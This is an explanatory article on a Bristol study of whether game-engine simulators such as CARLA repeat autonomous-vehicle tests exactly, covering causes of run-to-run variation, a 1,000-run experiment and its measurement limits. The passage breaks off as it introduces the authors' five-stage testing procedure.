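# Kerstin Eder and colleagues on whether game engines give repeatable tests of autonomous vehicles

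## Why simulated driving tests need to be repeatable

Developers of autonomous vehicles do much of their testing in simulation. A program computes a virtual street with cars and pedestrians, the driving system under test steers one of the cars, and the testers check how it drove. A growing number of these simulators run on game engines, which are built to compute the motion of objects and draw the scene in video games. In *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a simulator gives the same result when someone repeats a test. CARLA, the open-source driving simulator they examined, did not always do so.

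Four of the six authors, Greg Chance, Abanoub Ghobrial, Kevin McAreavey and Kerstin Eder, worked at the University of Bristol's Trustworthy Systems Laboratory. Séverin Lemaignan and Tony Pipe worked at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, University of the West of England. Chance and Ghobrial contributed equally as first authors. Eder, the last author, heads the Trustworthy Systems Laboratory and works on verification, which means gaining confidence that a system meets its requirements, using both mathematical proof and simulated tests, according to the University of Bristol's profile *Professor Kerstin Eder*. The group posted a preprint in April 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* published the final version online in June 2022 and in print in its November 2022 issue.

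Three British projects paid for the work, and two of them had vehicles to test. CAPRI was developing driverless passenger pods for places such as airports, hospitals and shopping centres, and ROBOPILOT was developing self-driving electric delivery vans. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* page says that in both projects, researchers from the two universities had to devise and run the software that checks the vehicle's decision-making, with extensive use of vehicle simulation. The third funder was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Functionality, a research project that ran from November 2020 to April 2024. The University of Bristol's *CAPRI (Connected & Autonomous POD on-Road Implementation)* page compares the intended result to a "Digital MOT", after Britain's annual roadworthiness inspection. It also says that nobody can test a large system completely,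 so the laboratory had to build up evidence that a vehicle deserves trust, without a strong proof. If that evidence consists of simulated runs, it matters a good deal whether repeating a run gives the same result.

### How a simulated test works

Road mileage alone is a slow way to gather evidence. In earlier work on generating tests, *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) cited an estimate that a fleet of 100 cars would need to drive 275 million miles, which would take 12.5 years, to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A tester would learn little from most of those miles. In simulation, the tester can make rare events, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, happen often.

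The method for doing this systematically comes from chip design, where verification can take up to 70% of the design effort. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) applied it to robots that hand objects to people. In their setup, a test generator produces the situations, a driver feeds them into the simulation, a checker tests whether the system responded correctly, and a coverage collector records what the tests have exercised.

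For a driving system, the checker works on a trace, which is a log of every actor's position at regular intervals during one run. An actor is anything in the scene that can move or change, such as a car, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. The trace must satisfy a set of rules called assertions. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, took their assertions from the UK Highway Code, the official rules for British road users, and translated them into database queries that return a pass or a fail at each time step.

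One of these rules requires a driver to have a safe distance ahead before overtaking. Harper and colleagues defined the start of overtaking as the moment the car first enters the adjacent lane. The query compares the gap to the nearest oncoming vehicle at that moment with the distance the car needs. Other assertions cover the time before or after such a moment. For example, when a car crosses into a motorway exit lane, a query can check whether its indicator has been on continuously for the previous five seconds. Others must hold at every step of the trace. Nearly all of these assertions depend on where things were and when, so a small shift in a logged position can turn a pass into a fail.

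Simulated tests are useful even to engineers who can prove properties of their design. A control system may satisfy each rule when engineers verify the rules one at a time. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) describes using simulation to check whether the system satisfies all the rules together in one scenario.

Coverage measures how much of the code and how many situations the tests have exercised. When the coverage collector shows a gap, engineers write or generate tests to fill it. In the 2019 study by Chance and colleagues, an assertion required the car to avoid a pedestrian whenever possible. At 20 miles per hour the car needed 12 m to stop, so a test in which the pedestrian stepped out closer than that was of little use because the collision was unavoidable. The researchers counted a test only if the pedestrian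 entered a zone that began at that 12 m distance and extended about 9 m beyond it.

Game engines suit much of this work. Chance and colleagues say they offer plausible physics, scenes realistic enough to test the software that interprets camera images, and easy control over every actor. A team can set one up with far less trouble than a road trial, and can connect real vehicle hardware to it if needed. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which studios use for games and films. Smyth (2020), in *Converging gaming and AV simulator technologies*, named Ford, General Motors and Toyota among the companies that had invested heavily in game-engine simulation.

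### What goes wrong when runs differ

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the simulated car brakes, stopping 3 cm short of her. When the tester repeats the run with the same software, street and pedestrian, the car goes 5 cm further and hits her. Software engineers call such a test flaky, because its collision check can pass or fail even though nothing has changed.

Debugging is harder when a simulated test can't be repeated. An engineer who sees a collision can still study the trace of that run, but she can't reliably check a fix by changing one line of the driving system and running the test again. If the car now stops short, she may have fixed the bug, or the outcome may have changed by chance. Automated debugging has the same problem. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, worked with a technique that cuts a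 failing test down, piece by piece, to the smallest part that still fails. When outcomes vary, a shortened test may pass because the cause of the failure was removed, or because the failure just didn't recur. Valle and colleagues had to repeat runs and compare them statistically, which multiplies the running time of a method that was already slow.

Coverage becomes unstable for a similar reason. If a simulator's positions vary by a few centimetres between runs, a pedestrian near the 12 m line from the pedestrian tests might enter the car's path 12.02 m ahead in one run, which counts towards coverage, and 11.98 m ahead in the next, which doesn't. The engineers may record the situation as tested and move on, then find it uncovered when they rerun the suite.

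The most worrying result for safety is a test passed by luck, because nobody goes looking for it. If a dangerous scenario ends in a collision in one run out of 20, a test suite that runs it once will report a pass 95% of the time. It would take 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the collision at least once. Chance and colleagues warn that such unstable outcomes lead to false confidence in the system under test.

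A random seed is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of apparently random choices, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Araiza-Illan and colleagues generated their tests from seeds so that they could repeat them. But a seed for the test generator fixes only what goes into the simulator. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran a single CARLA test five times and got two different outcomes, even with the traffic seed fixed.

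### Determinism, variance and accuracy

A simulation is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same starting state and the same history of actions by all the actors. The definition includes actions because runs can differ without any fault in the simulator. For example, one system that Valle and colleagues studied was software that assigns lifts to waiting passengers. The simulator was deterministic, but the software chose lifts using a randomised search, so the same passengers could get different lifts on different runs. A test of whether a simulator is deterministic therefore has to hold the actions fixed.

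Chance and colleagues use terms from mechanical engineering and statistics to describe simulators that are not fully repeatable. They compare the simulator to a manufacturing process whose product is data. For example, a machine meant to make bolts 10 mm wide will not make them all identical, so an inspector measures a batch and looks at the spread. Variance is the statistical measure of that spread, and a machine with a small variance has high precision. Tolerance is the limit beyond which quality control rejects the product.

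In the simulator, the batch is a set of traces from repeated runs of one test. The simulation variance, in square metres, measures how widely an actor's positions at a given moment are spread around their mean across the runs. Its square root, the deviation (σ), is easier to picture because it is in metres. If half the runs put a car 5 cm ahead of its mean position and half put it 5 cm behind, the deviation is 5 cm. Eder and colleagues compare the tolerance with the maximum deviation (max σ), which is the largest deviation of any actor at any moment of the test. They define tolerance as a limit on variance but state it in centimetres, so in practice it limits the deviation.

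Eder and colleagues took the maximum deviation over actors and moments so that averaging would not hide a period of high deviation. But the deviation at each moment is itself a kind of average over runs, so it can understate a rare event. If 999 of 1,000 runs agree perfectly and one puts the car 10 cm away, the deviation at that moment is only about 0.3 cm. A tester who cares about the one odd run should also look at the individual traces.

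The acceptable tolerance depends on what the assertions are meant to distinguish. Chance and colleagues judged 1 cm suitable for their urban scenarios. A tolerance of 1 m would be too large to distinguish a near miss from a collision, while a trillionth of a metre would be so small that trivial disturbances in the computation would exceed it. Chance and colleagues expect other testers to choose their own tolerance, taking into account the speed of the vehicles.

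A simulator can be repeatable without being accurate. Accuracy is how close the mean result comes to a reference value, which for a driving simulator would usually be the real world. If the machine that should make 10 mm bolts makes every bolt 11 mm, it is perfectly precise but inaccurate. Likewise, a simulator with too much grip between tyre and road might stop the car 2 m too early in every run. Its tests would be perfectly repeatable, but the driving system would pass some that it ought to fail. Repeating a test cannot reveal this kind of error, so someone has to compare the simulation with measurements from real vehicles.

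Comparing simulators can at least reveal errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites studies in which the same driving scenario gave inconsistent results when rerun in one simulator, and others in which results differed between simulators. If two simulators each give the same result on every run but differ on where the car stops, at least one of them is inaccurate. Matching results would not prove that both are accurate, since they could share the same mistake.

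A simulator can rarely be fully accurate, because an exact replica of the world would take too much modelling and computing. Chance and colleagues accept that most tests don't need full accuracy. But engineers can't easily debug without repeatability, which a simulator can offer even when it models the world only roughly.

### What players need and what testers need

Game developers have had little reason to make their engines repeatable. Players want a game to respond at once and look smooth on whatever computer they have at home, and engines often give up some accuracy and precision to respond quickly. In a game, it does no harm if the same move leads to a slightly different crash the second time, and Chance and colleagues suggest that the variation might even make the game more enjoyable. Game developers also don't make it a high priority to find and fix every bug. Testers of driving systems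 need a faithful picture of the road and the same outcome from the same actions, but developers designed the engines mainly for performance.

Determinism in game engines had therefore attracted little research when the Bristol group took it up. They asked how to assess whether a simulation environment is deterministic, and how to measure and control its variance. Measuring and controlling the variance is probably more useful to testers, since a simulator that never repeats a run exactly may still repeat it closely enough for them to distinguish a near miss from a collision.

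## What can make a game engine give different results

### The game loop and its time steps

A game engine runs in a loop. On each pass, it reads the inputs, such as a player's key presses or a driving system's commands, updates the physics one or more times, and draws one frame. A slow computer may complete 20 passes a second and a fast one 100, so the engine needs a rule for how much simulated time each pass covers.

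The physics calculation advances simulated time in time steps (dt). At each step, the engine calculates an object's new speed from the forces on it, and its new position from its speed. Real speeds change continuously, so this is an approximation whose error depends on dt.

A car that brakes from 10 m/s at a steady 6 m/s² for one second travels exactly 7.00 m. A simulation gives a shorter distance if it updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to move the car. Most commercial game physics engines use this order, according to Fiedler's *Integration Basics*, a tutorial for game programmers. This example is an illustration, not CARLA's own method. With a time step (dt) of 0.1 s, the first step cuts the speed to 9.4 m/s and moves the car 0.94 m, and after ten steps the car has gone 6.70 m. With dt = 0.05 s, it goes 6.85 m. The car falls short because each step moves it at the speed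 it reaches only at the end of that step. The shortfall per step is ½ × 6 × dt², so halving dt makes each shortfall a quarter of the size but doubles the number of steps, which halves the total shortfall.

A car that travels 6.85 m on every run is inaccurate but repeatable. The distance varies when the time step dt changes between runs. If one frame comes late, and a single step of 0.1 s replaces two of 0.05 s, the car travels 6.835 m. That one late frame changes the distance by 1.5 cm, which is more than the 1 cm tolerance.

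Many games nevertheless use a variable time step. The engine measures how long the last frame took and uses that as the next dt, so that the game keeps pace with real time. CARLA does this by default, but *Configuring the simulation*, a page of its manual, warns that such simulations are "not repeatable" and attributes this to rounding errors in the arithmetic. In the braking example, though, the change in step length affects the result far more than rounding could. Very long steps can also produce physically impossible results. For example, a fast object may be in front of a wall at one step and behind it at the next, without ever touching it.

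A semi-fixed step has a maximum dt. If the maximum is 0.05 s and a frame took 0.12 s, the engine takes two steps of 0.05 s and one of 0.02 s. The physics stays plausible on slow machines, but the length of the leftover step still depends on how long the frame took. In the braking example, covering 0.15 s with steps of 0.05, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.025 s instead of three equal ones would shift the car by about 4 mm. Fiedler, in *Fix Your Timestep!*, considers a semi-fixed step good enough for most games but not for exact repetition.

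For exact repetition, he recommends a fully fixed step. After the same 0.12 s frame, the engine takes two steps of 0.05 s and carries the remaining 0.02 s over to the next frame, so every step is the same length. The picture can fall slightly out of time with the physics, so engines often smooth the motion by estimating positions between or beyond the computed ones. Chance and colleagues note that this could affect tests of the software that interprets camera images.

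A game with a fixed step can also fall behind real time if a step takes longer to compute than the time it covers. The engine then tries to catch up by running extra steps, which puts it further behind. Testers can avoid this by letting the simulation run slower or faster than real time, as CARLA does with a fixed step, because no player needs it to keep pace. They can also switch on synchronous mode, in which the simulator halts after each update until the controlling program signals it to continue, so that a slow driving system doesn't miss an update. Chance and colleagues used synchronous mode and a fixed step (dt = 0.05 s) in their experiment, and regard the fixed step as essential.

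Physics often needs shorter steps than drawing does, so some engines divide each pass into sub-steps. *Physics Sub-Stepping in Unreal Engine*, by the engine's maker, Epic Games, gives an example in which a pass of 0.05 s, with a limit of 0.025 s per sub-step, becomes two sub-steps. Later versions of CARLA allow up to ten sub-steps of at most 0.01 s each, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*. If a tester chose a fixed step longer than 0.1 s, the physics could not cover all of it.

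Sub-steps of equal length don't harm repeatability. But Unreal Engine computes them in a separate thread, a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others, and reports collisions only after the last sub-step. When several threads share the work, a fixed dt no longer guarantees that everything happens in the same order.

### Scheduling and parallel execution

Chance and colleagues compiled their list of other possible causes mostly by reasoning from the literature on software and hardware. They measured the effects of Unreal Engine's settings, the simulator's priority on the computer and binding the simulator to one processor core. They also checked the computer's memory for faults. They did not run separate experiments on rounding, random seeds or how route-finding breaks ties, so their conclusions about those are based on reasoning.

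A modern processor has several cores, each of which can run one thread at a time (or sometimes two). When there are more threads than cores, the operating system's scheduler decides which runs next, and it may choose arbitrarily among threads of equal priority. Suppose one thread moves a pedestrian into the road while another checks whether the car needs to brake. If the check runs before the pedestrian moves, the car brakes one step later than it otherwise would, and at 10 m/s with a step of 0.05 s it travels another half metre. Graphics processors have the same problem on a larger scale, since they split a calculation among many cores, whose finishing order can vary.

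Scheduling can also change how much work the simulator does in each pass of the game loop. If another program starts during a run, it takes processor time from the simulator, and Chance and colleagues point out that each pass may then include fewer physics updates. Using a fixed time step in synchronous mode should prevent this, though the order in which threads run can still vary. More rarely, according to CARLA's manual, an overloaded simulator can lose a command sent individually. The manual recommends sending commands in batches, which either take effect or return an error.

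The paper gives two different answers on how much thread scheduling matters. Its review of causes concludes that ordinary scheduling should not affect results unless the tester changes the scheduling policy, the operating system or the machine, or unexpected threads start during a run. Its later recommendations, which draw on the experiment, suggest that thread scheduling may be a major contributor to the variation. This remained a hypothesis because the researchers could not finely control the order in which threads ran.

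The simplest controls are to close every program the simulation doesn't need, keep the scheduling policy the same, and give the simulator a higher priority, which in the experiment reduced the variance but didn't eliminate it. A stricter approach comes from rr, a debugging program that Mozilla's developers built to catch tests that fail only occasionally. It runs all of a program's threads on a single core, so no two can access the same memory at once, and the developers can control their order. The program runs slower as a result, because its threads can't run in parallel.

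Timing has also affected results outside game engines. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving simulation whose results varied over 30 identical runs, even with sensor noise switched off. The researchers traced this partly to software components that exchanged messages without waiting for each other, so the results depended on how long each computation took. The other cause was the vehicle's motion controller, which used a non-deterministic method to solve its equations. Chance and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving out the driving system and giving their vehicles set paths. They advise testers to treat the driving system as a separate source of variation.

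### Floating-point arithmetic

Programmers often blame non-repeatable results on floating-point numbers, the usual way for computers to store fractions. A computer keeps only a limited number of binary digits, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. So the computer rounds, and the rounding depends on the order in which it adds the numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

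Chance and colleagues call it a misconception that rounding in floating-point arithmetic makes a program non-deterministic. Rounding produces the same error every time, and so adds nothing to the variance, provided the computer follows the international standard for floating-point arithmetic and the program, hardware, configuration and order of operations stay the same.

The order of operations is the weak point in that list. It can change if someone recompiles the program with settings that let the compiler rearrange sums, or moves a calculation from the main processor to the graphics processor. It can also change from one run to the next if several threads add their results to a shared total as they finish. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) studied this variation in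 parallel programs and how performance changes when deterministic additions replace such additions on graphics processors. They note that the errors build up in programs that repeatedly feed a result into the next calculation, and physics simulations are programs of this kind.

A difference in the sixteenth digit is far below any tolerance a road tester would choose, so it matters only if something magnifies it. A collision is a likely candidate, because a minute difference in position can decide whether two bodies touch at this step or the next, or at what angle. Bulat and colleagues found that their repeated CARLA runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged. Their result doesn't show whether rounding was involved, but if it was, the order of operations was probably stable during ordinary driving and varied only once the engine computed the impact.

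Among later researchers, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) still name floating point as a suspected cause in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, and Valle and colleagues list it alongside event scheduling and thread interleaving. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms, but something else has to change that order first. Some authors would avoid floating-point numbers altogether. Whole-number arithmetic would make sums independent of their order, but it wouldn't help with the pedestrian and the braking car, where the order changes which decision the program makes.

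### Memory speed and memory errors

In a computer with non-uniform memory access (NUMA), a core can usually reach its own block of memory faster than one that belongs to another core. If the scheduler puts the simulator on a different core in the second run, the same calculation may take slightly longer. Chance and colleagues judge that in most cases this will only slow the run. The result differs only if the delay changes the order in which tasks run. Binding the simulator to one core lowered the variance only slightly when the researchers tried it.

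Memory errors can also change the results. Faulty hardware, electromagnetic interference or a cosmic ray can flip a single bit from 0 to 1 or back. If a car's position of 50 m is stored in 32 bits, one flipped bit could move the car by 16 m or by a few thousandths of a millimetre, depending on the bit. Because these errors are random, they could easily spoil one run out of many.

Commercial computing centres use error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs single flipped bits. The researchers' computer didn't have it, but they ran standard test programs on its main and graphics memory and found no faults. Such tests can reveal a defective chip but can't rule out a later error caused by a cosmic ray. Chance and colleagues consider the risk minimal unless the simulation runs for thousands of hours or the background radiation is high. Verifying autonomous vehicles typically takes thousands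 of hours, however, so teams running large test campaigns have good reason to pay for error-correcting memory.

### Random seeds and engine settings

Simulators use random numbers to vary the weather, move pedestrians and steer background traffic. Fixing the seeds makes these choices repeat, but the tester has to find every component that uses random numbers, including any outside program connected to the simulator. CARLA 0.9.11 added the option to fix the behaviour of background traffic with a seed, but only in synchronous mode (CARLA, 2020). The Bristol researchers had tested the older version 0.9.6.

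Chance and colleagues also advise testers to keep to one version of CARLA and Unreal Engine, because they had seen results change between versions, and to keep the map of walkable surfaces that pedestrians use to plan their routes unchanged. Lighting, reflections from wet roads and the speed at which the engine loads surface textures also matter in tests that involve camera images. According to CARLA's later manual, testers should reload the virtual world for every repetition. They should also switch on synchronous mode before loading the world, since timestamps may otherwise differ between runs and cause small differences in the physics and the traffic lights.

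Unreal Engine also has options that seem meant to fix this problem, including one called Enable Enhanced Determinism. The researchers tried it in a preliminary study with a pedestrian and a moving block, along with a command-line option for deterministic behaviour, strict control of floating-point arithmetic and running without graphics. None of these reduced the variance significantly compared with the default settings, so they went back to the defaults. Strict floating-point control stops a compiler from rearranging sums but doesn't fix the order in which threads finish, so this result doesn't show whether rounding contributed to the variance.

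### Route-finding

Pedestrians in CARLA navigate using A*, a common method for finding the shortest route through a network of points. The program keeps a list of points it could explore next and scores each one by the distance covered plus an estimate of the distance left. It explores the point with the lowest score, adds that point's neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

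Sometimes two points have equally good scores. For example, when a pedestrian has to walk round a square kiosk, the routes to the left and right may be the same length. If the program picks between them at random, she may pass on the left in one run and several metres away on the right in the next.

The list is called a priority queue, and the type of queue determines how such ties are settled. A stable queue takes whichever point was added first, while an unstable one follows some other rule. The most common kind, a binary heap, arranges the points in a tree so that the program can find the best one quickly, and it settles ties by the points' positions in the tree. This rule is arbitrary, but the same point is chosen every time if the program builds the heap in the same way. Chance and colleagues concluded from Unreal Engine's documentation and source code that CARLA uses a binary heap,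 so its route-finding should be deterministic.

They also describe how the pedestrian's route could still change. A program may process its options in order of their hash values, numbers it computes from data to look things up quickly. If a software update changes how the program computes them, the points go into the heap in a different order, and the pedestrian may take another route of the same length. A stable queue wouldn't prevent this, since its choice also depends on which point went in first. But it would make an engineer more likely to notice that something has changed, because insertion order is easier to understand.

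The paper contradicts itself on how a queue must handle ties. Its detailed discussion accepts any queue that resolves them consistently, but the summary a few paragraphs later requires a stable queue. CARLA meets the first requirement but not the second. The detailed discussion is sounder, because repeatability requires only that the queue resolve the same tie the same way every time.

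## The CARLA experiment: six scenarios, each run 1,000 times

### The junction and the set-up

The researchers based their experiment on a virtual T-junction from their work on verifying an urban transport system. The map measured 354 m by 170 m. Cars travelled up to 70 m and pedestrians up to 25 m, all along fixed waypoints 10 cm apart. For each run, 10 to 20 seconds of simulated time was enough.

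The six scenarios form three pairs, each with one scenario that includes a collision and one that doesn't. In the first pair, two cars meet at the junction. The second pair adds a pedestrian on a crossing, who either gets across or is struck by one of the cars. The third has only pedestrians. Chance and colleagues included collisions because their preliminary work in Unreal Engine had suggested that contact with solid objects makes runs diverge.

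A PID controller drove each car instead of a driving system. This simple feedback program compares the car's motion with its planned route and corrects the error. The planned route was the same in every run, but the steering and throttle commands could differ. The controller should not start a divergence by itself, because it gives the same commands whenever the car's motion is the same. But once something else has moved the car, the controller responds to the new position. On an open road, that probably pulls the car back towards its route. After a crash, it may send cars that came to rest at different angles along quite different paths.

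The experiment ran CARLA 0.9.6 on Unreal Engine 4.22, in synchronous mode with a fixed time step (dt) of 0.05 s. All the runs used one Alienware gaming desktop with an Intel i9-9960X processor, 64 GB of memory and an NVIDIA RTX 2080 graphics card.

To test whether a busy computer makes runs less repeatable, the researchers ran programs alongside CARLA solely to occupy the main and graphics processors. They raised the load on both from 0 to 95%, so the results don't show which matters more. The percentages are approximate readings from system monitors, though the researchers also call them additional load. The 0% level can only mean no added load, since CARLA needs some processing capacity to run. Anyone applying these percentages to another machine has to choose between the two meanings.

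The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times because, in a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly but three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation. With 1,000 runs, that chance falls to 5%.

### Measuring the spread

The simulator logged every actor's position at intervals of 0.1 s, or every second time step. For each actor a and each time t, the researchers calculated the variance of the position across the repeated runs, σₐ²(t). They then took the largest value:

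Ψ = max over all a and t of σₐ²(t)

The maximum deviation (max σ) is the square root of Ψ. If the highest variance in any actor's position at any moment is 0.0004 m², then max σ is 0.02 m, or 2 cm.

Calculating the variance also needs care. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, can return the wrong variance if the programmer chooses an unsuitable precision for the data. MATLAB may switch to several threads without warning once the data set is large enough. Chance and colleagues point out that this could introduce into the analysis the same kind of imprecision that the tester is looking for in the simulator.

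Their 1 cm tolerance is small compared with the distance a car travels in one time step. At 10 m/s, a car covers 50 cm in a 0.05 s step, so if it were one step behind in half the runs, the deviation would be 25 cm.

### What the runs showed

The table gives two maximum deviations for each scenario. The unrestricted figure covers all load levels and the whole run. The restricted figure leaves out loads above 75% and everything after a collision.

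| Test | Actors | Collision | max σ, unrestricted | max σ, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two cars | None | Over 1 cm, at loads above 75% | At most 0.98 cm |
| 2 | Two cars | Car and car | 0.31 m | At most 0.98 cm |
| 3 | Two cars, one pedestrian | None | Over 1 cm, at loads above 75% | At most 0.98 cm |
| 4 | Two cars, one pedestrian | Car and pedestrian | 0.59 m | At most 0.98 cm |
| 5 | Pedestrians only | None | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m | At most 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m |
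| 6 | Pedestrians only | Pedestrian and pedestrian | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m | At most 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m |

Collisions involving a car had the largest effect. Tests 2 and 4 exceeded the tolerance at every load level, even on an otherwise idle computer. At loads up to about 75%, the deviation stayed within 1 cm until the impact and then jumped. The largest deviation was 0.59 m, which means at least one run must have put an actor 59 cm or more from its mean position.

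In Test 4 at 25% load, a car hit the pedestrian about 6 seconds into the run, and the car's position immediately began to vary between runs. A second car wasn't involved in the collision, but its position also began to vary about 5 seconds later. Chance and colleagues conclude that any collision can affect the repeatability of every actor in the simulation. One delayed divergence in one scenario is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and they don't identify a mechanism. The first car may have disturbed the second car's path, or the collision may have changed the order of later calculations for both. Either way, testers can't assume that an actor's position is still repeatable just because that actor wasn't in the collision.

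CARLA deletes a pedestrian after a collision, according to a footnote in the paper. The struck pedestrian appeared to stay within tolerance throughout, but the flat line from 6 seconds onwards gives no information about how a pedestrian moves after being hit. If CARLA also deleted pedestrians who walked into each other, Test 6 has the same problem. Later versions may behave differently, since the release notes for CARLA 0.9.11 describe animations that simulate damage when a pedestrian is hit.

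Tests 1 and 3, which had no collisions, stayed within tolerance up to about 75% computer load and exceeded it at higher loads. This is surprising, because a fixed time step in synchronous mode should keep a slow computer from affecting the physics.

The pedestrian-only tests help to narrow down the cause. Their deviation was 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ m, less than a hundredth of the width of an atom, and it was almost the same at every load level. The logged positions were most likely identical, with the deviation coming from rounding in the variance calculation. Unreal Engine 4 stores positions as 32-bit numbers, which at 50 m from the origin are a few thousandths of a millimetre apart, so if even one run had differed by the smallest possible amount, the deviation would have been far larger.

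If so, heavy load did not make CARLA skip or add whole updates in those tests. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7 cm per time step, so if just one run in 1,000 had missed one update, the deviation would have risen to about 2 mm. The variation must come from something that affects cars but not pedestrians. The obvious candidates are wheel and suspension physics, and the feedback controller, which could enlarge an existing small difference.

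These tests also provide some evidence against pedestrian route-finding as a source of variation, which Chance and colleagues had suspected from earlier evidence, but they don't settle the question. With a waypoint every 10 cm, the program had almost no route-finding to do, so it would rarely have found two equally short routes.

### Attempts to reduce the variation

Restricting the data to loads of 75% or less and removing everything after a collision brought the largest deviation in any test down to 0.98 cm, just within the 1 cm tolerance. However, the 75% cap appears to have been chosen using those same runs. A fresh set of 1,000 runs on the same machine could easily have slightly exceeded 1 cm, so the cap is better treated as a rough guide to this computer's behaviour than as a safe limit.

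The researchers also looked for a fix that would let them keep the excluded data. In the preliminary study, neither Unreal Engine's determinism options nor running the test as a packaged program instead of inside the engine's editor had helped significantly. But that study had no cars. Since cars account for all the measurable variation in the CARLA experiment, the options might still be worth trying on them.

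Raising the simulator's priority helped more. The Linux program nice sets a program's priority for processor time, from −20 (highest) to 19 (lowest), with a default of 0. The researchers repeated Test 1, the two cars that don't collide, 1,000 times with different priorities, at 0% and 75% added load. Raising the priority significantly reduced the variance at 75%, while lowering it from the default made little difference. But even at the highest priority, the runs at 75% varied more than those at 0%.

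Chance and colleagues suggest that the gap may remain because nice doesn't give full control over scheduling. That is plausible, since nice affects how the simulator competes with other programs but doesn't fix the order in which the simulator's own threads run. Another possible explanation is that the added load also occupied the graphics processor, which nice doesn't control.

Binding the simulator and the test script to single cores reduced the variance by only about 2%, and the researchers didn't use core binding in the other tests. By comparison, they reported that the variance changed by a factor of 10¹⁴ when a car hit a pedestrian, though mainly because the runs hardly differed before the impact.

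The result counts against the simplest version of the scheduling hypothesis, in which runs differ because threads on separate cores race each other. Putting the threads on one core should stop that race, but the variance hardly changed. Scheduling could still be the cause, because threads that share a core take turns, and the order of those turns can vary. The evidence for this is only indirect. Load made the runs less repeatable, and priority partly reversed the effect.

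### What the maximum deviation can miss

Chance and colleagues wanted a measure that would expose rare failures. If a single run fell outside the tolerance, they write, "it would be critically important to detect this". Their formula only partly meets this aim, because the variance at each moment is still an average over the runs.

Their own preliminary result shows how much that average can hide. Suppose that 997 runs agree exactly and three put an actor 10 cm away in the same direction. The proportion of stray runs is p = 0.003, and the deviation is

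σ = 10 cm × √(p(1 − p)) = 10 cm × √(0.003 × 0.997) ≈ 0.55 cm

That is well within the 1 cm tolerance, even though three runs were off by 10 cm. The test would fail only if those three runs were off by about 18 cm. If only one run in 1,000 strayed, it would have to be off by about 32 cm, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

Adding runs makes a single stray run harder to detect, even though it makes a rare failure more likely to happen at least once. In 100 runs, a stray run breaks the tolerance if it is about 10 cm off, but in 10,000 runs it could be almost 1 m off and still pass.

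Whether the measure detects a timing error also depends on the car's speed. If one run in 1,000 puts a car one time step behind, at 10 m/s it is 50 cm out of place in that run, the deviation is 1.6 cm, and the test fails. At 5 m/s the car is only 25 cm out of place, so the deviation is 0.8 cm and the test passes.

In the restricted results, a deviation of 0.98 cm therefore still allows individual runs to be much more than 1 cm from the mean. If the positions followed the usual bell-shaped distribution, about 31% of runs would be more than 1 cm away. If a single stray run caused the whole deviation, it would be about 31 cm off. Chance and colleagues describe their tolerance as ±1 cm, which a reader could easily take to mean that every run stayed within 1 cm of the mean.

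The failures are not in doubt, because a standard deviation above 1 cm always means that some run was more than 1 cm from the mean, but the passes need checking. A simple remedy is to report the greatest distance of any single run from the mean alongside max σ. In the preliminary test, that distance would have been about 10 cm, which readers would have noticed.

### How far the results reach

The experiment shows that CARLA 0.9.6 did not always repeat a run on this computer, even with fixed routes, a fixed time step and synchronous mode. One counterexample is enough to show that a simulator isn't deterministic. But Chance and colleagues warn that the particular numbers may not transfer to other hardware or software. A different graphics card or a newer version of CARLA could move or remove the 75% threshold.

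The CARLA runs do not establish what caused the variation, because they included no second engine for comparison and did not separate Unreal Engine from CARLA's own code, the cars' controllers or the script that ran the tests. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, summarise the experiment as having found that the variation stems from CARLA's reliance on Unreal Engine, which may well be right but goes beyond what the experiment tested.

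The experiment did not include a driving system, so it did not show how much the variation matters in a real test. A driving system reacts to the scene, so it might correct for a shift of a few millimetres, or it might brake one step later and change the rest of the run. The traces also contained only positions. Two runs could match to the millimetre while the cars pointed in slightly different directions or the virtual cameras recorded different reflections, and a camera-based system might respond to either difference. Osikowicz and colleagues later put a driving system in control of a car in CARLA 0.9.15 and counted how often a test's verdict changed.

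## The recommended procedure and what later tests of simulators found

### The five stages

Because the 75% load limit may not hold on another computer, Chance and colleagues set out a procedure for testers to find the limits of their own simulator. It has five stages: experimental design, simulator settings, external settings, execution and analysis. At the end, the tester should know the conditions under which repeated runs stay within tolerance.

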